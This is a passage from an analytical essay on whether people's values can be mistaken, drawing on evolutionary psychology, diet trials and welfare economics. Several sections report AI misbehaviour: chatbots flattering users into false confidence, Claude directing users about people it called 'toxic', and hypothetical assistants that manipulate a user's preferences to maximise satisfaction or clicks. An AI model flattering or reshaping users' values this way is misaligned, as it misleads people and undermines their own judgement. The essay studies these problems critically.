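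| Disgust at a safe food | A false alarm | Error if the person would enjoy it | Error only if the person also wants to eat it | Varies | Varies |

Disgust is a false alarm, but the mechanism that raises it may be in perfect order. Suppose that eating contaminated food costs an animal 100 units of fitness and refusing safe food costs it 1. If p is the probability of contamination, the animal does better to refuse whenever

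100p > 1 − p,

which is true whenever p is above about 1%. An animal with the best possible sense of disgust would therefore refuse a great deal of safe food. Someone who can't face a perfectly good blue cheese has a response that is wrong about the cheese and sensible as a policy. An AI might tell him the cheese is safe, but unless he is hungry or would like to enjoy it, there is nothing to put right.

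Hostility is a harder case because it mainly harms other people. Under every standard in the table except function, whether a valuation is a mistake depends on the feelings, wants or thoughts of the person who has it. Under function, it depends on what helped that person's ancestors. None of these standards directly counts the harm to the family who lose their farm. A man might reject his own hostility after reflection or with better information, especially if he already cares about fairness. If he would not, engineers who still want an AI to treat his hostility as a mistake need a moral standard that counts what it does to the neighbours.

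## What happens to values in conditions they were not formed in

Dearnaley expects people to be wrong about what they value mainly when they are out of distribution, meaning in conditions unlike those that formed their values. The term groups together at least three different situations. A stimulus may be stronger than any people had met before, a cue may no longer predict what it once did, or a question may be so new that existing values don't answer it.

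A rule that used to work well can fail when a stimulus is stronger than any the rule was formed on. Suppose the fruit in a forest ranges from 5% to 15% sugar, and the sweeter fruit is always more nourishing. An animal that takes the sweeter of any two foods will eat well there. But if it is offered a fig and a boiled sweet that is nearly all sugar, it will take the boiled sweet, even though the fig is more nourishing, because its rule was never tested above 15% sugar.

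A cue can fail without being any stronger than usual. In a village, laughter is a good sign that something funny has happened. The recorded laughter on a television comedy is no louder, but the producers add it to every joke. Many viewers smile in response, even though they can't use it to tell which jokes are funny.

Aeroplanes raised the question of whether American landowners owned the air above their land. A farmer in 1900 could believe that he owned it without limit and not be mistaken about anything he cared about, since hardly anyone could fly over his land. In the Supreme Court's 1946 majority opinion, which Sotala quotes, Justice Douglas warned that private control of the airways would expose every transcontinental flight to "countless trespass suits". If a flight crossed 5,000 properties and each owner could charge $10, the airline would owe $50,000 for one trip, and any owner could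 forbid the flight.

The farmer's reasons for wanting the air answer part of the question. If he wanted light, quiet and room to build, a plane three kilometres up hardly affects him, while one that flies just above his barn every morning takes away his quiet. At some heights in between, his quiet conflicts with other people's travel, and he may have had no opinion about that until somebody asked. Even someone who knew exactly what farmers wanted in 1900 would still have had to choose how far up his property extended, though from a narrower range of heights.

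People in these situations need different kinds of help. Smaller portions might help someone who faces a stronger stimulus, and accurate information might help someone who relies on a cue that no longer works. Someone who faces a new question hasn't made a mistake yet and needs to decide.

### What diet trials show about appetite

The best-known experiment on modern food suggests that Dearnaley's standard example, the love of sugar and fat, is less simple than a response to a stronger stimulus. Hall and colleagues (2019) had ten men and ten women live for 28 days on a ward at the US National Institutes of Health. Each ate ultra-processed food, meaning mostly industrial products, for two weeks and unprocessed food for the other two, in random order. According to *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake*, a later analysis of the data, participants ate alone and received portions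 containing twice the energy they needed. They could eat as much or as little as they liked. The two diets, as served, contained the same amounts of calories, sugar, fat, fibre and salt.

People ate about 508 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet than on the unprocessed diet. *Ultra-processed foods consumption and health-related outcomes*, a review of controlled trials, reports that about 280 of these came from carbohydrates and 230 from fats, with no significant change in protein. Participants gained 0.9 kg in two weeks on the ultra-processed diet, including 0.4 kg of fat, and lost 0.9 kg on the unprocessed diet.

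Both diets offered the same amounts of sugar and fat, so a love of these does not explain the gap by itself. Participants also rated the two diets as equally pleasant. *Ultra-Processing or Oral Processing?* notes that this result did not confirm the idea that people overeat processed food because it is unnaturally delicious, and considers calories per mouthful and eating speed as other explanations. If those are the causes, the overeating looks more like the failure of a fullness cue than a response to a stronger stimulus. A person who stops when she feels full will take in more energy if her food is calorie-dense and she eats it quickly.

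Other researchers have drawn different conclusions from the same 20 people. *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake* attributes people's lower intake to the unprocessed diet and proposes a role for "human nutritional intelligence". *Time to revisit the passive overconsumption hypothesis?* reports that people are sensitive to the calories in energy-rich meals. Both findings fit badly with the idea that people simply want as much energy as they can get, which Nettle and Scott-Phillips also reject.

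Later trials found effects in the same direction as Hall's, but smaller. *Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk*, a review, describes the UPDATE trial, in which 55 people with overweight or obesity ate freely from two diets that both followed British dietary guidelines. They lost about 2% of their body weight on the minimally processed diet and 1% on the ultra-processed one. The trials in the review lasted between two days and eight weeks, and *When Ultra-Processed Foods are Eaten* advises caution about predicting long-term weight from a short trial.

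These experiments are good evidence that a change of food can alter how much people eat within days, even when they like both diets equally. They are weaker evidence for evolutionary mismatch, because an unprocessed menu from a hospital kitchen is not a Stone Age diet, and nobody measured what appetite did for foragers. The trials also don't show whether anyone made a value error. A participant who wanted to keep his weight steady could fairly complain that the food had led him to eat too much, while one who didn't mind gaining a kilogram would have no complaint, although her body had responded in the same way.

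### Agreement as a failed cue

People also use agreement as a cue. Suppose Tom has quarrelled with his sister and thinks it equally likely that he was right or wrong. His friend would side with him 90% of the time if he was right and 40% of the time if he was wrong. When the friend sides with him, the probability that he was right rises to

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 0.69.

A chatbot that would side with him 95% of the time if he was right and 90% if he was wrong raises it only to

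(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.51.

If Tom treats the chatbot's agreement like his friend's, he will be much too sure of himself.

The numbers are invented, but chatbots do agree with people a great deal. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In one test, the models responded to 2,000 posts from an online forum whose members had judged that the writer was in the wrong, and on average they sided with the writer in 51% of cases. A forum's vote doesn't prove who was right, and companies have since released newer models, but in 2025 it was clearly easier to get approval from a model than from a human stranger.

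In their most realistic experiment, Cheng and colleagues had 800 people each discuss a real quarrel from their own lives, over eight rounds, with a chatbot set up either to agree or to disagree with them. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the agreeable version rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologise, put things right or change their own behaviour. Two further experiments, in which 1,605 people read invented replies to written dilemmas, produced larger effects. Telling readers that a reply came from a person rather than an AI made no significant difference.

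The experiment compared flattery with criticism, since the disagreeing chatbot was told to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable" (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, preprint). No group talked to a neutral chatbot or to nobody, so flattery could have made people surer of themselves, criticism could have made them less sure, or both. Participants reported their intentions straight after the chat, and the researchers did not check who later apologised. The researchers also did not know who had been at fault in the 800 quarrels, so some participants who felt less need to apologise may not have owed an apology.

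Much of the harm would be false belief rather than value error. The agreeable chatbot was less likely to mention the other person or their point of view. If Tom never thinks about how his sister felt, he may misjudge what happened while caring about her as much as ever. His liking for the chatbot is closer to a value error. People rated the agreeable version's replies about 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Agreement between friends is valuable partly because it isn't automatic, but people seem to keep enjoying agreement even when it is automatic. By the standard of experienced liking, however, someone who expects a pleasant chat and gets one has made no mistake.

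### Values handed over to an AI

It is harder to find out whether chatbots change what people care about, and not only what they believe. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They distinguish three ways an AI can lead someone astray, using the example of a person deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. The AI might give her the false belief that the forest is scrubland. It might pressure her into ranking economic needs above a forest she cares about, which Sharma and colleagues call an inauthentic value judgement. Or it might write a public comment for her that doesn't express what she thinks.

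Since a transcript seldom shows what a person really values, the researchers mainly counted conversations that could lead to such distortions. They rated the risk to value judgements as severe when the user systematically handed moral questions to the AI, for instance by writing that they trusted only its ethical guidance. This happened in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations, or roughly 150 to 1,500 in the sample. Moderate or severe risks of any of the three kinds appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those about software. In some conversations, Claude called people it had never met "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users what to do about them, without helping the users work out what they wanted.

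The researchers also looked for cases where the harm had actually occurred. They found people who had acted on false beliefs that the AI had confirmed, and people who had sent messages Claude drafted and then regretted it. A typical remark was "it wasn't me". They found distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, distorted actions in 0.018%, and distorted value judgements in none.

The zero is weak evidence that such cases are rare, because the method could hardly have found them. Sharma and colleagues relied on signs such as regret, and they acknowledge that many people who regret a chatbot's advice never come back to say so. Also, if a conversation changes what the woman cares about, she will judge the change by her new values and may see nothing to regret. Regret is a sign of changes that failed to take hold, so a complete change would be counted as zero, just as no change would.

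The other figures need some caution too. Two of the researchers work at Anthropic, and another version of Claude did the sorting. Its ratings were within one step of human judges' ratings more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four steps, from "none" to "severe", so a rating of "mild" counts as close enough when the human said "moderate". In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, the risks increased between late 2024 and late 2025, though the people who gave ratings may also have changed. These users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people's immediate preferences may conflict with their longer-term interests, but also that people may have a robust desire to defer. If that desire is robust, some of these users may be getting what they would still want however long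 they thought about it.

### Concern for distant strangers

Unfamiliar conditions do not always produce value errors. If they did, people would have to give up some of the values they are proudest of. Suppose a woman in Norway sees a photograph of a sick child in Malawi and sends money for medicine. For nearly all of human history, anyone who could see a suffering child was nearby and quite likely related to the child. The photograph separates the sight of the child from nearness and kinship, much as the recording separated laughter from jokes. Few people would call her gift a mistake, because the child is real, the medicine works, and she wanted to help a child.

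Some philosophers even count the lack of an ancestral use in such a value's favour. Evolutionary debunking arguments, such as Street's, challenge a value by appealing to its evolutionary origin. According to *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that belief in universal benevolence, roughly the view that everyone's good matters equally, escapes this challenge. They argue that natural selection can't explain why people hold the belief, because it would have made our ancestors less likely to survive and reproduce. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) examines what debunking arguments mean for AI.

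That argument does not show that universal benevolence is true, since a belief can survive one objection and still be false. The belief might also be a by-product of something that did evolve, such as care for one's own children combined with a general ability to reason. But when a response did not help anyone's ancestors, Dearnaley takes that as a sign of a mistake, while de Lazari-Radek and Singer take it as a reason to trust the response. Knowing the response's evolutionary history is therefore not enough to decide between them.

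### Corruption and growth

The woman in Norway might say that television and travel had widened her sympathies, and a man who has spent a year watching conspiracy videos might say that they had opened his eyes. An AI that talks to people every day will change some of their values whether or not it tries to, so its builders need some way to tell growth from corruption.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows how easily a system could get this wrong. In one example, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant has learned to maximise her future satisfaction, so it soothes her worries about health, which works better than nagging her. She ends up eating badly and feeling content, an outcome that would have horrified her when she made the request.

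Their example of Bob puts numbers on the problem. At each step, an AI either shows Bob conspiracy theories or does nothing. To Bob as he is now, each showing is worth −100. One showing turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and to that Bob each further showing is worth 100. Count doing nothing as 0, and suppose that the AI scores every step by how Bob feels at the time. If it shows him conspiracy theories at every one of n steps, its total is

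−100 + 100(n − 1) = 100(n − 2),

which beats doing nothing whenever n is greater than 2. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems trained to maximise clicks over time come close to pursuing this goal.

The obvious fix is to score everything by Bob's initial preferences, so that the AI would leave him alone. But if Bob already believed in conspiracy theories when he bought the system, it would keep feeding them to him forever, even if he would otherwise have lost interest. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". They also adapt a case from Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet but he makes no effort to become one. An AI could motivate him, but he would come to dislike the life of a poet. His present preferences favour the AI motivating him, even though his later preferences would oppose it.

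Carroll and colleagues call such situations normatively ambiguous, meaning that no course of action is best by every set of preferences the person might come to have. They compare eight definitions of alignment that allow for changing preferences, and find a flaw in each. Some encourage the AI to influence people in ways they might not want, and others make it so cautious that it would often do nothing.

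Bob's scores don't establish that he has been corrupted, though most readers feel sure he has. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence look desirable. In one such story, piano lessons take the place of the videos. A boy dreads the lessons, but the first few make him love music, and from then on he values every lesson. His scores could be exactly the same as Bob's, yet many parents would be glad to have started him on the lessons. An AI with access only to the scores could not distinguish the two cases.

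The two cases must differ either in how the change came about or in what the person ended up valuing. One natural test is to tell people how they came to hold a value and see whether they keep it. The boy can learn that his parents bribed him with ice cream to practise and still love the piano. If Bob learned that a system had picked his videos because believers watch more of them, he might recoil. This test is useful but can fail, because Bob's new beliefs may have taught him to dismiss such disclosures as part of the plot. His reaction reveals less when the corruption is more thorough.

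It helps to ask people beforehand as well. Someone can agree to a kind of influence without knowing how it will turn out, as when people join a debating society or go to live abroad. Bob could agree to hear arguments he dislikes, from both sides, and refuse a feed designed to keep him watching. An AI that respected such agreements would avoid some of the worst cases without stopping anyone's values from changing. But the agreements would still reflect the values Bob had when he made them, so a man who already believed a conspiracy theory might agree only to hear more of it. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without any theory of which preferences count when someone changes.

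### Moral concern for constructed minds

Dearnaley's most contested use of his theory is his claim that moral concern for AI is a category error. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* contains the full argument.

1. Anything that evolved has drives to survive and to serve its own interests, and others cannot simply remove them. When such beings are similar in power, it often pays to make allies of them, and moral concern and fairness are the terms of the alliance.
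2. People who build an AI can, if alignment is possible, build it to care only about human well-being.
3. There is then nothing to bargain with it about, so giving it moral weight applies a strategy for dealing with evolved beings to something of a different kind.

Dearnaley argues that whether a mind deserves moral weight doesn't depend on what it is made of. A human uploaded to a computer would deserve it, because the upload's motives would have evolved. Silicon minds that people bred in the physical world until they had their own survival drives would also deserve it. He says consciousness doesn't matter either, because only a partner's responses matter in evolution, so the argument would be the same whether or not an AI could really suffer. He grants that the conclusion feels exploitative to people today, and compares an aligned AI to the cow in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*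 that wants to be eaten.

A commenter replied that "a sentient being's suffering matters, full stop", and that he would not want to switch this conviction off even if it was an error in evolutionary terms. He also denied that it commits anyone to taking risks, since granting rights to other people doesn't oblige anyone to accept serious danger from them. He said society could store a dangerous AI, inactive, until it was able to look after it. Dearnaley did not object to storage if it was secure.

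The two agree on more than this. Dearnaley corrected the impression that he flatly denies moral weight to AI. He is neutral about the weakest language models, and cautiously supports granting moral weight to poorly aligned models near human ability that behave like people, if nobody can build safer ones. He firmly opposes building anything more capable than people that is not well aligned. But the models he would cautiously include are also constructed, so his argument seems to depend on whether a being has interests that its makers failed to shape, with evolution only the usual way for that to happen.

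They also discussed an AI that could copy itself a million times. If every copy had a vote, it would win every election. The commenter pointed out that an uploaded human could do the same, so the problem can't come from the AI being constructed. One could split each original's single vote among its copies, so that a thousand copies would have a thousandth of a vote each. Dearnaley had reached a similar view about uploads. The commenter then asked about an emulated human who had never had a body. Engineers would have made this person, but from a design that evolved, and a theory based on origin needs a rule for which of these facts counts.

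The remaining disagreement is about what moral concern is for. Dearnaley compares giving an AI moral weight to trying to drink from a mirage. But a thirsty traveller wants water, and the commenter does not want an ally. Proof that an AI could never be an ally would give him no reason to change his mind, while proof that it felt nothing would give him a very good one. His concern can therefore be mistaken, but Dearnaley's argument does not address what would make it mistaken.

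Dearnaley thus treats the case as a failed cue, since fluent talk no longer indicates an evolved being, while the commenter treats it as a new question that can be answered by applying an old value. Evolutionary history cannot show which of them is right, for the same reason that a frog's history cannot show whether it is snapping at flies or at small dark moving things. Among people's ancestors, the beings that could suffer were largely the same ones worth having as allies, so selection could have favoured concern for either. Even if researchers proved that it favoured concern for allies, the commenter could accept the finding and still care about suffering, as the woman in Norway can accept the history of her sympathy and still send the money. *Defending Sentientism*, which holds that only conscious beings have interests that matter, similarly argues that damage does not matter morally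 just because avoiding it may help an organism survive.

Dearnaley warns that giving rights to powerful AI could lead to human extinction. The commenter accepts this danger but still has his concern, so the warning doesn't settle the question either.

Knowing how a response originated still helps to find where it might go wrong. Talk was once an excellent sign of a mind with feelings, because only people talked. Language models trained on human writing would produce much the same talk whether or not they felt anything, so people who judge by talk alone could see suffering where there is none. They could also miss it in a system that had feelings but did not express them as people do. An evolutionary account gives a reason to check for both mistakes, but researchers would have to study the AI itself to find out whether either has happened.

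## What a theory of value errors would have to contain

Dearnaley asks for a theory of errors but does not say what would count as one. The difficulties of the evolutionary, brain-based and idealising views suggest that it would need seven parts:

1. An object, meaning the urge, learned value or considered judgement that the theory assesses.
2. A standard of error, with a reason for accepting it.
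3. A mechanism that explains how the valuation goes wrong.
4. Conditions in which the valuation is reliable, which researchers can check without already knowing the right answer.
5. A test that separates value errors from false beliefs.
6. A rule for what to do about an error, including doing nothing or asking.
7. A limit, so that the theory does not condemn every value that has a cause.

Suppose Leila is planning to open a café. For years she has shown her plans to a friend and loved it when he praised them. Now she shows them to a chatbot every evening. It praises nearly all of them, and she enjoys that just as much. Is her pleasure in the chatbot's praise a mistake?

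### What could be wrong with enjoying praise

A theory of value errors has to specify what it evaluates, or we could mistake a fault in one thing for a fault in another. In Leila's case, the object is the glow she feels when she reads a compliment, rather than her lasting wish for people to admire her work or her considered opinion that praise is worth seeking. These can go wrong separately, since she might decide that praise is overrated and still glow. The AI systems in *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* ask about loving sugar and getting diabetes as if this were a single thing, but it includes a taste, a way of eating and an illness, and many people have the taste without the other two.

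The glow can be an error only by some standard, such as its biological function or Leila's own reflection, and someone has to explain why that standard should count. The same problem arises in behavioural welfare economics, which studies how to judge what is good for people whose choices are inconsistent. A common model describes people as giving extra weight to the present, which many economists call a bias and leave out when they measure welfare. Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, objects that the same model fits people who are happiest living in the moment and who think too much when they plan ahead. He suspects that the usual standard may appeal to successful workaholics because they believe everyone should be more like them.

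If a theory of value errors gives no reason for its standard of error, its defenders can change standards from case to case. Dearnaley calls both overeating and moral concern for AI maladaptive, but he appeals to what people themselves think on reflection only in the case of overeating. By that standard, the commenter who wants to keep his concern about suffering is not making an error.

### How the pleasure could mislead

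Specifying a mechanism makes "error" a claim that researchers can test, rather than just a term of disapproval. Leila's friend mostly praised her good plans, so she may have learned to enjoy praise because good results tended to follow it. The chatbot's praise gives her the same pleasure without the good results. If she enjoys praise only because she learned to associate it with good results, the pleasure should fade after some months of empty compliments. If praise has become what Sotala calls an intrinsic value, or if approval is rewarding from birth, as Byrnes thinks, the pleasure could last indefinitely. The mechanism also suggests other places to look for errors, such as applause that a theatre pays for.

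However, knowing how people choose does not supply a standard for judging whether they chose wrongly. Bernheim imagines economists who agree that people choose the option with the highest score *s* among those whose other score, *u*, exceeds a threshold. To add some numbers, suppose the threshold is 5 and a diner is choosing between stew, with *s* = 9 and *u* = 6, and fish, with *s* = 5 and *u* = 8. All the economists correctly predict that she will order stew. One thinks that *u* measures how good a dish is for her and *s* measures how much it catches her eye, and concludes that she should have ordered fish. Another thinks the reverse and concludes that she ordered the better dish.

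The theory also has to specify when a valuation is reliable. Otherwise it can be circular, as Bernheim describes. Economists identify mistakes as choices that conflict with people's true preferences, but they infer those preferences from the choices that are not mistakes. To avoid this, they need a sign of reliability that they can check independently.

In Leila's case, researchers could collect 200 old café plans, half of them from cafés that did well, and show them all to the friend and the chatbot. Suppose the friend praises 80 of the good plans and 30 of the bad ones, while the chatbot praises 95 of the good plans and 90 of the bad ones. The researchers would then know that the friend's praise is a much better sign of a good plan than the chatbot's, even though they don't know whether Leila's own plan is any good.

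It is harder to check whether the glow reliably indicates what Leila values. Researchers could at least see whether she gives the same answer when rested as when tired and discouraged. But they would have to assume that rest improves her judgement, which they could not confirm from the old plans.

Bernheim also makes the useful demand that a person who is said to choose by mistake would choose differently in at least one setting. If an economist claims that Norman, who never orders salad, really prefers it but always gives in to habit, Bernheim refuses to accept the claim unless some setting would overturn the habit. His demand would also exclude the claim that a man who always takes cake hates it and always chooses what he hates. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that observation cannot supply assumptions of this sort, but this one is modest.

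### What the praise is worth

Leila may be enjoying the chatbot's praise because she thinks it shows that her plan is good. If so, she has a false belief, and the researchers' figures can correct it. Suppose she starts out thinking that her plan is equally likely to be good or bad. After her friend praises it, the probability that it is good is

(0.5 × 0.80) / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.30) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 0.73.

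Her chatbot has the same rates as the one that sided with Tom against his sister, so its praise again raises the probability only to 0.475 / 0.925 ≈ 0.51.

She would need about eighteen independent opinions as weak as the chatbot's to learn as much as she does from her friend's. Asking the same chatbot eighteen times would not help, because its answers are not independent. She would learn more if it failed to praise her, since the probability would then fall to

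(0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.10) ≈ 0.33.

These differences matter if she has money at stake. Suppose a good café would earn her €30,000 and a bad one would lose her €40,000. After her friend's praise, opening the café would earn her about €10,900 on average, but after the chatbot's praise it would lose her about €4,100. If she opens the café because the chatbot praised the plan, she is making a mistake about the facts.

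To find out whether there is also a value error, someone has to correct the belief and see what remains. In Bernheim's example, Norma chooses a yellow box over a red box of apples, then opens the yellow box and finds pears. If she says only that she wishes she had picked the red box, she may have changed her mind. But if she says she had forgotten about the pears and expected bananas, she has identified a false belief.

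Leila might likewise say, "I thought it only praised good plans," and stop enjoying the compliments. Her pleasure would then have depended on the false belief. But suppose she looks at the figures, stops relying on the chatbot for business advice, and still enjoys hearing it call her plan brilliant. The remaining question is about her values, and the answer may depend on which of the standards we apply.

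| Standard | Is the remaining pleasure an error? |
|---|---|
| Function | Yes, if pleasure in praise evolved to mark real standing with others; no, if it evolved only to make people seek praise |
| Experienced liking | No, if the praise is as pleasant as she expects |
| Consistency | Only if it interferes with something else she wants, such as honest criticism |
| Own reflection | Yes, if she decides that she wants only praise she has earned |
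| Full information | Depends on whether a fully informed Leila would want her to keep it |

A theory without this test would treat both versions of Leila alike. An AI that used it might keep explaining the chatbot's error rates to the Leila who already understood them, or try to change the other Leila's taste for praise when showing her a few figures would have been enough.

### When to act

A theory of value errors needs a separate rule for what to do, because finding an error does not show that anyone should correct it. The man who can't face a safe blue cheese may be better off left alone. Others can also have a reason to step in when someone is making no error. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) gives the example of a parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate. The parent is acting for the child's good, but the child is making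 no mistake, because the chocolate really is pleasant.

In Leila's case, the best help may have little to do with the glow. Without any advice, she would lose €5,000 on average by opening the café, so she should not open it. If she asks her friend and opens only if he praises the plan, there is a 55% chance that she will open, and her average gain is

0.55 × €10,909 ≈ €6,000.

The chatbot's opinion doesn't help with this decision, because she should stay out of the café business whether or not it praises her. A helpful AI could suggest that she ask her friend before signing a lease. It could also ask whether she would like blunter comments, and otherwise leave her to enjoy her evenings.

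Dearnaley gives part of a rule. He would let people do as they like when little is at stake, and he says it is extremely important to keep options open when a choice is irreversible and someone might regret it. This fits Leila well, since a lease is much harder to undo than an evening of compliments. But the rule depends on how much is at stake, and people can disagree about that too. A religious community may think a change in its children's faith matters more than anything a doctor could measure.

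### Why a cause is not enough

Leila may enjoy praise from her friend and from the chatbot because of the same response to approval. If having such a cause made her pleasure in the chatbot's praise a mistake, her pleasure in her friend's praise would be a mistake too. So would a father's love for his daughter, which also has causes in his brain and his species' past. A theory on which all of these were mistakes would be useless for finding errors. It would also undermine its own standards, because people's habits of reflection have causes too.

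Dale and Saad count evolutionary debunking arguments among the best empirically motivated arguments for changing values, so the limit should not rule out every objection based on a value's history. A sensible limit would let a value's history count against it only when the history identifies a failure by an accepted standard and shows that the value is an instance of that failure. The figures for the old café plans count against Leila's trust in the chatbot because they show that its praise carries almost no information. They count against her pleasure only if she, or someone with a good reason, thinks the pleasure ought to track good plans.

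Bernheim applies a similar limit to addiction. In earlier work with Antonio Rangel, he argued that addictive substances disrupt a dopamine system that learns which cues predict rewards, so that it exaggerates the connection between cues and rewards. He thinks this justifies disregarding some choices people make around drug cues, but not impatient choices in general, because the evidence concerns a particular fault in the brain that most impatient people don't have.

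### Which choices economists disregard

Behavioural welfare economists have had to build something close to the required theory. Economists usually judge a policy by what people would choose, but some choices are plainly mistakes and don't reveal what people prefer. Bernheim's standard example is the American visitor to London who looks left, sees nothing and steps in front of a bus.

Bernheim counts a choice as a mistake if it meets two conditions. First, the person has misunderstood the options or their consequences, despite having the information. Second, the person would choose differently from the same options without the misunderstanding. The pedestrian's choice meets both. Norma's choice meets the first when she misremembers the pears as bananas, but it meets the second only if she prefers apples to pears. Otherwise she has made the right choice for the wrong reason. Economists can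 look for misunderstandings by testing whether people grasp the relevant concepts, by studying attention and memory, or by asking Norma what she thinks is in the boxes.

A person's choices may still conflict after the mistaken ones are set aside. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2009) proposes a way to use them anyway. Roughly, it counts option *x* as better than option *y* for a person if the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available. If the person sometimes chooses *x* and sometimes *y* when both are available, it does not rank them.

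For example, in an experiment that Infante and colleagues describe, students who had been given a coffee mug would sell it for a median of $7.12, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at a median of $3.12. If one person gave both answers and understood both questions, the framework would support only the conclusion that the mug was worth between $3.12 and $7.12 to that person. Like Dearnaley's partial ordering, it leaves some comparisons undecided when people's preferences do not settle them.

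### The rational agent inside the person

Many economists treat inconsistent choices as errors and try to reconstruct what a person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and perfect self-control. Infante and colleagues call this approach "preference purification". They argue that it treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and that nobody has explained how this agent reasons or why its preferences would be consistent.

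They test the idea with Joe, who takes whichever of cake and fruit is more prominent on a cafeteria counter. They imagine giving him Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, and call the result SuperReasoner. SuperReasoner knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If these facts do not settle which is better overall, and he still feels drawn to the more prominent one, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking it. In that case, perfecting Joe's reasoning would not reveal a hidden preference between cake and fruit.

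SuperReasoner is also a problem for the idealising view. Railton's informed adviser can tell Lonnie to drink clear fluids because Lonnie is dehydrated. But Leila might know everything about chatbots and still have no settled view on whether to keep enjoying their praise. Infante and colleagues accept that some cases are easier. If two companies sell identical electricity at different prices, a customer who picks the more expensive one has probably made a mistake.

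The objection is weaker against Bernheim than against most of his colleagues. He too thinks that "true preferences" are a fiction, and that people weigh up the different parts of their experience only when they must choose or answer a question. He responds to the criticism in *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (2021). Sugden reports in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage* that Bernheim replies that his framework recognises only errors of "fact or logic". It does not overrule direct judgements, which concern what a person wants for its own sake, so it needs no rational agent to correct them.

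Sugden concedes that the framework needs no inner agent to handle conflicting choices. He thinks the agent returns when economists decide which choices to set aside, and he gives an example from an experiment that Bernheim helped to run. People said how much various investments were worth to them. The researchers described each investment either by its final payout or by its rate of return. For example, $100 that earns 7% a year for ten years becomes

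$100 × 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $197.

Someone who doesn't understand compound interest may value "$197 in ten years" more highly than "7% a year for ten years", although they are the same investment. The researchers treated such people's valuation of the stated payout as the correct one. Sugden objects that payouts and rates are like two languages, neither more correct than the other. An untrained investor may never have converted the rate into a payout. She may just feel that 7% sounds dull, in which case she has no belief about the payout that could be false.

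Sugden is right that not knowing a formula does not prove that someone has a false belief. But the researchers could tell her that 7% a year comes to $197 and ask again. If she raises her lower valuation to match the other, she has probably learned something that matters to her. If she keeps giving two answers, Bernheim can record the range between them. Neither result requires an agent inside her who already knew the answer. The dispute has continued. *On the possibility of an anti-paternalist behavioural welfare economics* (2021) argues that Bernheim and Rangel's framework withstands Sugden's criticism, and *The econ within or the econ above* defends the guiding idea of preference purification without an inner agent.

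Bernheim's reply can't supply a theory of value errors, because his framework doesn't contain any such errors. He says that economic research has not shown that people like some things "too much" and others "not enough". He thinks an analyst who criticises what someone wants for its own sake simply disagrees with that person about what makes a good life. He also leaves moral objections, such as those to sadism, outside his measure of well-being, because economists have no special expertise in them. An economist using his framework would correct Leila's estimate of her café's chances but defer to her on whether to enjoy the praise. Dearnaley could borrow the framework's good method for disregarding false beliefs, but it wouldn't help him with the brother who knew what his sugary drink would do to him and still wanted it.

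### How the three views score

The table scores the evolutionary, brain-based and idealising views by what their defenders have supplied so far.

| Part | Evolutionary | Brain-based | Idealising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Partly: evolved preferences about outcomes, but the main example mixes a taste with its effects | Yes: separates urges, pleasures and learned concepts | Yes: what a person wants, or wants to want |
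| Standard and its authority | Partly: maladaptation, with no reason why it should overrule anyone | Partly: several standards, which often rely on the person's endorsement | Mostly: the person's own improved judgement, though improvements can diverge |
| Mechanism | Yes in outline: evolutionary mismatch | Yes: learning from reward, and ways it can fail | Partly: ignorance and poor imagination, with the details left to psychology |
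| Reliable conditions | Partly: the ancestral environment, which researchers can seldom check | Partly: they can check whether a reward still arrives, but not whether it deserves pursuit | Partly: nobody can create the full ideal, though small trials are possible |
| Test for false beliefs | No: treats a mirage and overeating alike | Partly: can correct predictions of reward, but may treat value errors as false beliefs | Partly: information removes false beliefs, but may change values at the same time |
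| Rule for action | Partly: depends on the stakes, then turns to reflection | Little: ways to weigh conflicting values, but not when to intervene | Partly: CEV acts where people's wishes converge |
| Limit | Partly: an evolved origin is no fault, but new uses of old responses are suspect | Partly: a learned origin is no fault, but drugs and pregnancy are hard to tell apart | Yes: a value stands if the person would keep it after learning its history |

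A theory with an excellent mechanism but no accepted standard cannot identify a single value error, so adding up the scores would be misleading. The brain-based view could explain Leila's glow in detail and predict how long it would last, but an AI relying on that view would still have no basis for deciding whether to discourage the glow.

The views fit together to some extent. Researchers can use evolutionary psychology to decide where to look for value errors, such as wherever something that was once hard to get, like the approval of others, has become easy to get. They can then use neuroscience and psychology to find out how the response works and whether it fades. The idealising view adds a standard that Leila has some reason to accept, since it appeals to her own judgement. An AI that combined these views would show her the chatbot's record, suggest an evening with her friend, and ask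 her a month later what she thought of the compliments.

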